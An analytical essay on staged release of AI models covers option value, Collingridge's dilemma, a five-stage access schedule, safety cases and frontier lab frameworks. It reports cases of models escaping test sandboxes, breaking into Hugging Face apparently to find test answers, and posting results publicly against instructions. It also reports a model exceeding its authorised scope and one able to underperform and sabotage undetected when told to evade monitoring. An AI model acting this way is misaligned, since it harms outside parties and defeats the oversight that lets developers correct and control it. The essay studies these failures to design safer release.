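The correction for option value may also be small. The OECD cites one of the few attempts to measure it, a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica. In that study, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits. A developer without a decent estimate of how much its model could help or harm people should probably work on that estimate first.

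### What only use can teach

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which can happen without starting a project, from dependent learning, which requires starting it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling any trees, but an oil company will probably have to drill a well to find out whether a structure off the Californian coast holds enough oil to sell. The chance of independent learning strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible project. The case for a small start is stronger when people can learn only by going ahead.

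A developer can learn a good deal about a model without releasing it. Its staff and outside testers can attack the safeguards, and other companies' releases may show what similar models do in public. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress especially fast just after researchers first have a powerful system to study, because until then they have had to work on weaker ones. But laboratory tests can't show whether nurses will stop checking a model's dosage calculations after six months of correct answers, so the developer has to let some nurses use the model to find out.

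The size of the first step depends on how quickly use produces knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann reply to a critic who assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. If so, the smallest possible trial is enough. In a trial on one ward, it might become clear within a week that nurses cannot read the model's output on their screens, but it might take a year of use in several hospitals to find out whether checking had declined.

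Learning more can also leave people less certain. In *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) note that research sometimes uncovers complications that show people never understood the subject as well as they thought. A developer should therefore decide before a trial what it will do if the results are confusing, since the easiest response will be to treat the lack of a clear warning as good news.

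### How good a trial has to be

In the earlier release example, if the model was dangerous, the vetted users always discovered the danger before the developer released it more widely. Suppose instead that they discover the danger with probability *d*, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Releasing the model to everyone is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000 = −10, and holding it back is worth 0.

If the model is harmless, vetted access still scores 80. If the model is dangerous and the trial reveals this, the loss is 50. If the trial misses the danger, the developer goes on to release the model to everyone and the loss is 1000. The average loss from a dangerous model is therefore 50*d* + 1000(1 − *d*), or 1000 − 950*d*. Vetted access is worth:

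0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × (1000 − 950*d*) = −28 + 95*d*

With perfect detection, the trial is worth 67, far more than either alternative. It beats holding only if *d* is above about 29%. Below about 19%, it is worse than releasing to all, because the public waits for the model and the trial catches too little to make up for the wait. A developer that runs a weak trial to look careful may therefore do more harm than one that runs no trial.

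The detection rate that a trial needs changes with the chance of danger:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Detection needed for vetted access to be best | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Release to all |
| 10% | 29% | Holding |
| 20% | 72% | Holding |
| 40% | 93% | Holding |

A fairly weak trial is good enough when releasing the model and holding it are worth about the same to the developer. This happens at a 9% chance of danger, where the trial needs only a 21% chance of detecting the danger if it exists. When the model is quite likely to be dangerous, a trial has to be excellent, and the developer would do better to test the model further in the laboratory before letting anyone else use it.

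False alarms also raise the detection rate at which vetted access beats holding. If the trial leads the developer to abandon one harmless model in ten, vetted access loses another 7.2 points, and at a 10% chance of danger the required detection rate is 37%.

Holding scores 0 in these calculations because the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose an outside laboratory will finish a test in a year that always reveals the danger. The delay reduces the benefit of a harmless model by 40 points, so waiting for the result and releasing the model to everyone if the test finds no danger is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The trial is then the better choice only if it detects danger at least about 86% of the time. If the laboratory's test catches only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 4, and the trial has to detect danger about 34% of the time. So the developer has to compare the trial with what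 it would learn by waiting. It also needs a separate estimate of *d* for each kind of harm, because forty honest law firms might notice nearly every invented court case but never discover that the model is good at blackmail.

### What a developer can take back

*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two meanings of the word that are more useful than the sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. A step may be irreversible because it removes flexibility that people might need later, or because it destroys something unique. Publishing weights is irreversible in the first sense. It removes little flexibility if ten equally capable models are already available for download, and a great deal if there are none. A loss would be irreversible in the second sense if the last fluent speaker of a language stopped teaching it because learners preferred to practise with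 a chatbot. This would be true even though the developer could switch off the chatbot.

Discoveries made with a hosted model can outlast access to it. If a chemist uses the model to find an easy way to make a nerve agent and posts the method online, closing the chemist's account will not withdraw the method. The same permanence is welcome when the discovery is beneficial, such as a cheap way to make insulin. Vetted access gives the developer some control over which discoveries spread, because it can require users to report dangerous findings privately before they publish anything.

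Users' dependence on a model is partly reversible. A court that relies on a model to interpret for defendants can hire human interpreters again, but this would take time, and it would be impossible if they had all retrained for other work. The OECD similarly notes that a cleared forest may grow back with different wildlife. It is better to ask how long a reversal would take and what it would cost than to label a step reversible or irreversible.

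Expectations are harder to measure. Once a benefits office has answered letters within an hour for a year, claimants will resent waiting three weeks, even though that seemed normal before. Developers also create expectations about their own releases. If a company announces that it will move from a trial to general access in March, customers will plan for March, and the company will be reluctant to act on a worrying result in February. It could avoid some of that pressure by announcing the tests the model must pass instead of a date.

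### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the general problem in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effects on air quality. The pollution is now well known, but whole economies depend on cars.

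Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly, and both discovering and correcting it should be inexpensive. Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his other advice. He wanted people to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong, and manage how a technology becomes entrenched. For example, a system of many small units leaves more options than a system of a few large ones.

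Staged release can avoid the dilemma only if the developer learns about the model faster than users come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to write discharge letters. In the second month, the staff could go back to typing the letters themselves within a day. By the third year, the hospital has no typists, and it may keep using the model even if somebody finds that it leaves out rare allergies. The hospital could track its dependence by switching the model off one day every three months. If each of those days goes worse than the last, there is less time left to correct mistakes before the hospital can no longer manage without the model.

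Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge's advice is therefore useless in particular cases if prediction is as hopeless as he says. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so people should try to keep the desirable ones, which also takes foresight. A less flexible approach may be reasonable for urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS. Croy takes the more moderate view that people can usually predict to some degree, and that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

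Croy is right about prediction. The detection threshold above, for instance, depended on an estimated 10% chance of danger. But the objection about cost is weaker for hosted models, because many developers would host them anyway to charge for their use, and being able to withdraw access then adds almost no cost.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering what people know separately from what they can control. It lists issues that have been harder to manage, including risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. A general-purpose AI model fits both descriptions. Its developer should expect to learn slowly, which is a reason to slow the model's entrenchment too.

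### Whether stages teach anything about values

Keeping a choice open can also be worthwhile when the doubt is moral, since people may come to understand the question better. But, as with the AI companions, a technology can change people's standards while they try it out. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this techno-moral change. For example, a friend who cannot be reached for two days may now seem inconsiderate, but hardly anyone would have thought so before mobile phones.

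Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that a single assessment at the start can never be enough. Society and technology shape each other, so a prediction goes out of date partly because people have reacted to it. They propose "ongoing normative assessment", in which people keep applying their existing standards to new facts and revising those standards in light of the facts. A release board that followed this advice would tally the harms at every stage and also reconsider what should count as harm.

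To show that later facts affect moral judgment, Dupuy and Grinbaum imagine a drunk driver who skids across a pedestrian crossing. People do judge him far more severely if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty. But this is a poor model for a release board, because the driver was equally reckless in both cases. Likewise, a developer that skipped its safety tests doesn't become prudent because nothing went wrong. Dupuy and Grinbaum's method also lacks a way to tell whether a revised standard is better than the old one or just more familiar.

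Suppose some schools begin using a model to mark essays. Most of their teachers object that pupils deserve to have a person read their work, but a year later most have stopped. Perhaps they found that pupils who got comments the next day, instead of three weeks later, rewrote their essays and came to talk about them, or perhaps they just got used to having the model mark essays.

If the teachers learned something, they should be able to say what it was and give reasons that are at least somewhat persuasive to people who have never used the model. The developer could present those reasons and the evidence to teachers at other schools. If those teachers are not persuaded, habituation becomes the more likely explanation. Teachers who have learned something should also still be able to state the old objection fairly, and they will often have new ones, such as that the model rewards a dull style,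 whereas habituation tends to remove objections without adding any. The schools could also go back to marking by hand for a term. If the old objection returns once teachers are reading the essays themselves, it probably faded only because nothing reminded them of what they had given up.

These signs can mislead. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that some things may be impossible to understand without experiencing them, so a good reason may not persuade other schools. Teachers may also want the model back simply because marking is tedious. But if nearly every sign points to habituation, the developer should not treat the fall in objections as moral evidence for expanding access.

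### The case against delay

Waiting also closes options. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* suggests asking to what extent a similar action taken later could still bring similar benefits with similarly little harm. A model that predicts which seed will survive a dry summer is much less useful to farmers if it is released a month after sowing. The OECD finds irreversible losses both in acting and in waiting on climate policy, because people cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions and may not be able to reverse the warming that occurs if they wait.

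Bostrom applies this thinking to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so Bostrom compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise that to 1,400. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This threshold depends on the size of the assumed gain, and would fall to about 33% if success added only 20 years.

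Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if research keeps making the launch safer. On these assumptions, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger by at least roughly 2.5 percentage points. If the danger starts at 20%, Bostrom's formula gives no delay when research removes 1% of the remaining danger each year, a delay of about 3.3 years when it removes 25%, and about 1.3 years when it removes 90%. The delay is shorter at 90% than at 25% because research removes most of the danger sooner. In more detailed versions, the best choice is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

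The calculation counts only the interests of people alive now, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to start by publishing an analysis that leaves out future generations. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He is most troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. A longer average life does not answer that objection, just as a drug company may not enrol people in a trial without asking them, however good the drug is.

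Most releases involve much smaller stakes than these. Delaying one model by three months loses only the lives that model would have saved in that time, not everyone who dies worldwide. If it would save 400 people a year by detecting sepsis earlier, the delay would lead to about 100 more deaths. It would still be justified if it removed a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 5,000 patients, because that would prevent 500 deaths on average.

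Bostrom's most useful idea for ordinary releases is to base the release date on evidence instead of fixing it in advance. In one version of his model, developers test the system repeatedly, launch it soon if it keeps passing, and keep working on it if it keeps failing. This works better than a fixed date, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Badly planned pauses can also backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to accept one later, and in the meantime the work may move to less careful developers. Some pauses never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. A release board can behave the same way, since at every meeting the risk of releasing the model is immediate and the benefits are months away. Setting a review date helps only if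 the board has also agreed which result would be good enough to release the model. Otherwise, it can use the review to set another date.

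## What each stage must establish before access expands

The result that would justify expanding access differs from stage to stage. The proposed schedule below divides a release into five stages. At each stage, the developer tries to answer both questions in that stage's row. The model moves to the next stage only when it meets the expansion condition.

| Stage | Question about effects | Question about standards | Evidence required | Expansion condition | Stopping condition | Person answerable |
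|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal use, including training and testing | Does the model stay within the limits set for it? | Which harms and benefits count, and to whom? | Tests of dangerous abilities; monitoring of every run that uses tools | Staff have explained every known breach and fixed its cause; the list of harms and benefits is public | The model reaches a system it had no permission to use | Head of research |
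| 2. Outside evaluators and government testers | What did the developer's own tests miss? | Who disagrees with the plan, and why? | Tests by outsiders with enough access and time | No unresolved finding could lead to a serious harm on the list; dissent is public | Testers find a serious danger that no safeguard covers | Head of safety |
| 3. Vetted users | What happens in real work, and to people outside it? | What do people who bear risk without access object to? | Incident reports; data on non-users; attacks on the safeguards planned for stage 4 | Benefits are real, the planned safeguards hold, and objectors have had an answer | The model's work leads to serious harm outside the programme | Head of the product |
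| 4. General access with safeguards | Do the safeguards hold against people nobody has vetted? | Has any finding met the agreed test for changing the weighting? | Records of misuse and of legitimate work blocked | A particular safeguard costs more than it protects | A universal jailbreak stays open longer than the agreed limit | Chief executive |
| 5. Fewer safeguards or open weights | What does this add to what people can already do? | Who may accept a permanent risk for others? | Comparison with existing tools; tests on copies retrained to remove safeguards | Weights go out only after a hosted trial without the safeguard, and if retrained copies add no serious harm | Hosted: serious harm rises. Open weights: none after publication | Chief executive, with the board's consent |

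For example, suppose a developer hopes to eventually offer everyone a new model that writes software and is good at finding flaws in it.

### Internal use

A developer's staff are a model's first users, and their use is more than preparation for release. A model that can run programs and use networks may harm people outside the company before it has any customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. They gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems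 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to the prototype.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent, a model working on its own with tools, exchange messages with other agents and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents began getting out by a different route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,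 companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

The on-call staff had to judge, during an investigation, whether the run was worth stopping. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages. Under the stopping condition in the first row, OpenAI would have stopped the work around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Such a strict rule would probably also stop many harmless runs, which is a real loss, but the developer bears it.

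OpenAI already treated staff use as a stage. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the break-in, describes a model that staff had told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited use.

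That is how a first stage should work, but the monitoring covered too little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. The first row therefore includes training and testing.

Under OpenAI's newer rules, when the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When the company replayed the July activity through its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

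A fast alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 20 September, another research model reached the internet during training. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now stop a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the remaining delay will come from deciding whether to give that order, so the stopping condition should require as little judgment as possible.

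Before it has results to defend, the developer should set the standards for this stage by publishing a list of the harms and benefits it will count. For the model that finds flaws, the list might include break-ins at hospitals and small firms, repaired software, legitimate work that safeguards block, and the loss of skill among junior engineers. It should also name anything the developer considered but decided not to count. OpenAI reported that the July incident had no impact on its customers' data or its products, so a list that counted only harm to customers would have left the incident out.

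### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer also has to be willing to keep a finished model at the first stage. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). Mint reported that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

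The model was also better than earlier models at complex tasks without human help. OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists with difficult work and one that reliably stops to ask. Tests can measure both tendencies, but not how many completed jobs would justify one unauthorised step. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a new version is an improvement if it finishes fifty more jobs in every thousand but exceeds its authority in five more.

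OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so the decision mostly delayed the capability. But Jain's reported remarks don't include a figure for how often a model may exceed its scope and still pass. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how narrowly this model failed, or whether its successor passed because it was better or because OpenAI had changed the threshold.

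In a statement quoted in Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use is reasonable for faults that affect only staff, such as a false report that a program works, but not for break-ins, because a model can attack other companies before it has any customers, as happened to Hugging Face.

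### Outside evaluators and government testers

Outsiders may test for things that the developer did not think of. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same two models in different simulations. Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute did not use OpenAI's standard safeguards, and thought that Astra might sometimes have detected that it was in a simulation. The results are compatible, because a model that avoids one kind of attack can still carry out another. But a developer with only its own result might have concluded that the new model was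 better behaved.

A finding of no danger is also weak evidence if the evaluators had too little time or access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they get comprehensive information and full access to its internals, and can retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for step changes in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days to test a model, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

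The developer should write into the expansion condition how much access evaluators get and for how many days. Full access makes theft and leaks more likely, though secure interfaces can reduce the risk. The head of safety is responsible for this stage and should reply in writing to every finding, including those the company decides not to act on. Evaluators' independence also matters, because a developer can choose people who rarely object.

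The practical way to deal with disagreement about standards is to record dissent. Before discussing the plan together, the evaluators and the developer's own reviewers could each write down whether they would expand access and why. The developer would then publish how many opposed expansion and their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The published record should separate two kinds of objection. One reviewer may believe that the safeguard will fail, which further testing can check. Another may accept that it works but think it unfair that large banks get the model before a credit union does. If the record shows only that five of seven reviewers approved, readers will not know which kind of objection remains, and the developer may spend months on tests that cannot change the second reviewer's mind.

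### Vetted users

In the example, the developer might now admit forty hospitals, banks and software firms for six months. It can then learn things that laboratory tests don't cover, such as whether hospitals install the repairs the model suggests. The expansion condition might require the forty to have repaired at least 80% of the serious flaws the model found. It should also require that paid attackers have failed to defeat the safeguards planned for the public, since honest participants have no reason to attack them. Even then, a trial with forty organisations often justifies very little statistical confidence about rare harms.

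If an outsider gains access to one bank's account, the developer can suspend that account. If a flaw found with the model leads to a serious break-in at an organisation outside the programme, the developer should suspend the whole programme until it knows how details of the flaw leaked. The head of the product is responsible for this stage because that person usually has the most to gain from a wider launch and could otherwise easily leave the problem to the safety team.

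Some of the people at risk will be outside the programme, including patients at other hospitals, customers of the credit union, and volunteers who maintain free software and may receive hundreds of reports of flaws at once. The developer can invite perhaps thirty such people to a panel, show them the plan, and ask what they object to and what would make it more acceptable. The volunteers might ask programme members to send a proposed repair with every report. The credit union might ask programme members to keep a flaw secret until the software's supplier has issued an update. Both requests are easy to meet, but a developer that talks only to its customers might never hear them.

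Hugging Face joined OpenAI's vetted-access programme for defenders only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A developer can look for such organisations before an attack by asking whose systems a model would probably target if it escaped or someone misused it.

A panel of thirty people cannot speak for every patient, and its approval does not mean that everyone at risk has consented. The developer may also reject a request, for example if keeping a flaw secret for a year would leave everybody exposed. But it should publish the objection with its answer, so that later reviewers can see what it knew when it went ahead.

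### General access with safeguards

Once access is general, anybody can look for a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a person can ask again. At Astra's refusal rate, twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if every attempt were independent. OpenAI therefore also uses automatic classifiers to catch dangerous exchanges, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards.

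A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor stopping condition. A better one is a limit on how long a known universal jailbreak may keep working. The developer might set the limit at three days and, if the jailbreak still works then, withdraw the affected function from everyone except vetted users. It should practise the withdrawal before people depend on the function. The chief executive should be responsible for the decision, because withdrawing a function from millions of paying customers is expensive and a more junior manager might hesitate.

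Safeguards also do harm when they block legitimate work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop some legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. A developer needs to record both misuse and complaints, because tracking only one would make it too reluctant or too willing to relax a safeguard.

By this stage a developer may also have findings that should change how much weight it gives to a moral view. It should decide in advance which findings would justify such a change. Otherwise it can reweight the views to suit whatever it wants to do next. Suppose everyone can use the model to write software, but only vetted organisations can use it to find flaws. The decision about the restricted function resembles the earlier example with three moral views, in which vetted access had an expected choiceworthiness of 16 and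 full release had 8. Suppose also that the board had given the equal-access view little weight because it thought organisations without the function would lose almost nothing.

The board could agree in advance to double the weight of the equal-access scores if thieves begin to target those organisations. Vetted access would then score 10 and full release 16, so vetted access would no longer be the better of the two. The plan that reserves free places for credit unions and clinics would beat both with 24.4. Such targeting would remove the board's reason for giving the equal-access view so little weight, but it would not prove that equal access matters more than the board thought.

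### Fewer safeguards or open weights

Before removing a safeguard or publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm the change would enable beyond what people could do anyway. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Analysts identify a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. The paper concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

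Suppose criminals using existing tools break into 200 small clinics a year. Analysts expect 210 break-ins a year if the developer hosts the new model with safeguards and 230 if it publishes the weights. The marginal risk of publishing is 30 break-ins a year compared with not releasing the model, and 20 compared with hosting it. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer that already hosts the model. The benefits of publishing should also be compared with those of hosting, because people who could have used the hosted model gain only what the download adds.

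The baseline can also move. If five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the number of break-ins by 10%, each developer can call its contribution small, but the total increase is 61%. A developer should therefore also compare the risk with its level in a fixed year before the first of these releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes "net new" risk one of five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI has also said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible when withholding a model would protect nobody, but if every company adopts the same rule, one careless release can lead all of them to lower their requirements.

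For open weights, the evidence must include tests on copies that skilled people have retrained to remove the safeguards. The developer should also first host the model without those safeguards for a limited group, so that it can restore them if harm rises. It can't do this after publishing the weights, which is why the last row requires the board's consent. The board can accept a permanent risk only on the company's behalf, and whether others should have a say is part of the question of who decides.

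### Safety cases

A developer may collect a lot of evidence without explaining why it justifies expanding access. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. OpenAI made them part of its stricter process in 2026.

Before general access, the main claim in the example might be that an untrained person could not use the model to shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day. This claim depends on narrower ones: the safeguards refuse such requests, monitors catch most of the attempts that get through, and staff suspend the account before the attacker has finished. Each needs its own evidence. If monitors take four hours to raise an alarm and the attack takes two, the argument fails, even if the safeguards and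 monitors did well in separate tests.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from doing so, that it can be trusted to behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first is the simplest, but developers can no longer make it once models become capable enough. OpenAI could not make it about the cybersecurity risks of GPT-6 Astra, because it judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

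The other arguments can weaken too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The tests do not show that Astra would do either without instructions, and OpenAI found that it broke security rules less often than its predecessor. But a safety case that relied on monitoring a model's written reasoning would need revision before being reused for Astra.

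A developer can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review three years later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer could reduce this danger by paying a second team to argue that the model should not be released. Even a good case does not settle how much risk is acceptable, so the top of the document should name the person who chose that level and record who disagreed.

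### Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, because some of its effects will appear only once it is in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he lists 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, which he groups under the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and acting justly.

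His first condition is that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. This would rule out using forty hospitals to discover a fault that laboratory testers could have found. Other conditions require monitoring the experiment, containing its risks, scaling up deliberately, avoiding lock-in, dividing responsibility clearly, and being able and willing to adapt or stop. The five stages follow these conditions fairly closely.

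They do less well on autonomy. Van de Poel thinks that people exposed to an experiment should know about it, be able to influence it and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body should approve it. None of these conditions was met for Hugging Face in July 2026, since it did not know that it was part of a test. A patient whose hospital uses software that the new model can attack will find it almost impossible to withdraw. Consultation is a partial substitute. Compensation may be another, since van de Poel thinks people should receive it where harm cannot be reversed. A developer could set aside money for this before the vetted stage, and the size of the fund would show outsiders how much harm the developer expects.

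Developers could release very little if they had to meet every condition in full, and some conditions conflict. For example, telling every affected organisation exactly what a flaw-finding model can do would also inform attackers, and thorough monitoring of users reduces their privacy. The conditions are more useful as a checklist, with the developer giving a reason for each one it does not meet. A developer that cannot offer withdrawal, for instance, should expect to need better evidence of containment.

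### What the companies' own frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that companies commonly plan to test models during training, before deployment and afterwards, and to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are in place. These policies are much more detailed about the decision to deploy than about expanding access later.

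OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, updated it in April 2025, and said in August 2026 that it would revise it again. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it, and those of a Critical model during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

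By November 2026 OpenAI had described a sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. The sequence recognises internal use as a stage, but its external stage covers everything from access for a few selected organisations to release to the general public. For Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would get access first, followed by a wider programme for defenders. *Path to Astra* gives this order but doesn't specify what must be established with the first group before the second gets access.

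The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases. When a model has capabilities that could cause severe harm through misuse, a corporate body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. The company also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. After release, it may update the safety case and safeguards as new evidence arrives. Because the misuse review is tied to general availability, it is less clear what is required before vetted users, who may number in the thousands, get access.

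Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has moved away from fixed conditions. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now commits to publishing regular risk reports on its models and a roadmap for improving safety. Under an earlier version, the company could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards only after showing that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. This is closer to an expansion condition, and it is a good template for the third row because it specifies what the developer must demonstrate and allows more than one way to do so.

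The frameworks also focus on measurable effects. OpenAI tracks a risk as a priority if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A sudden attack on a power grid fits these criteria better than a slow decline in nurses' checking or in the hours people spend with their friends, which may not fit at all. OpenAI has other policies for some such problems, and a catastrophe framework should not have to cover every moral dispute. But a developer that uses only its catastrophe framework to decide on expansion will have no agreed way to count harms that build up gradually. It could attach its list from the first stage to each launch decision and name a person responsible for each harm the framework leaves out.

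## How much a limited release can prove

In the proposed schedule, forty organisations use a model for six months before the public gets it. If none of them reports a serious incident, the strength of that record as evidence of safety depends on how many organisations took part, how closely anyone looked for harm, and how much those organisations resemble the people who get access next.

### The rule of three

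If each trial has a probability *p* of a harmful event, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* independent trials without an event, and call this the rule of three. A higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

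If none of 40 organisations has an incident, the bound is therefore about 7.5%, or one organisation in 13. With 200 organisations it falls to 1.5%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial cannot show that. A single incident among the 200 would raise the bound only to about 2.4%. Researchers can also choose a different level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small early studies of medical treatments. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, so the bound for 200 organisations without an incident is 2.3%.

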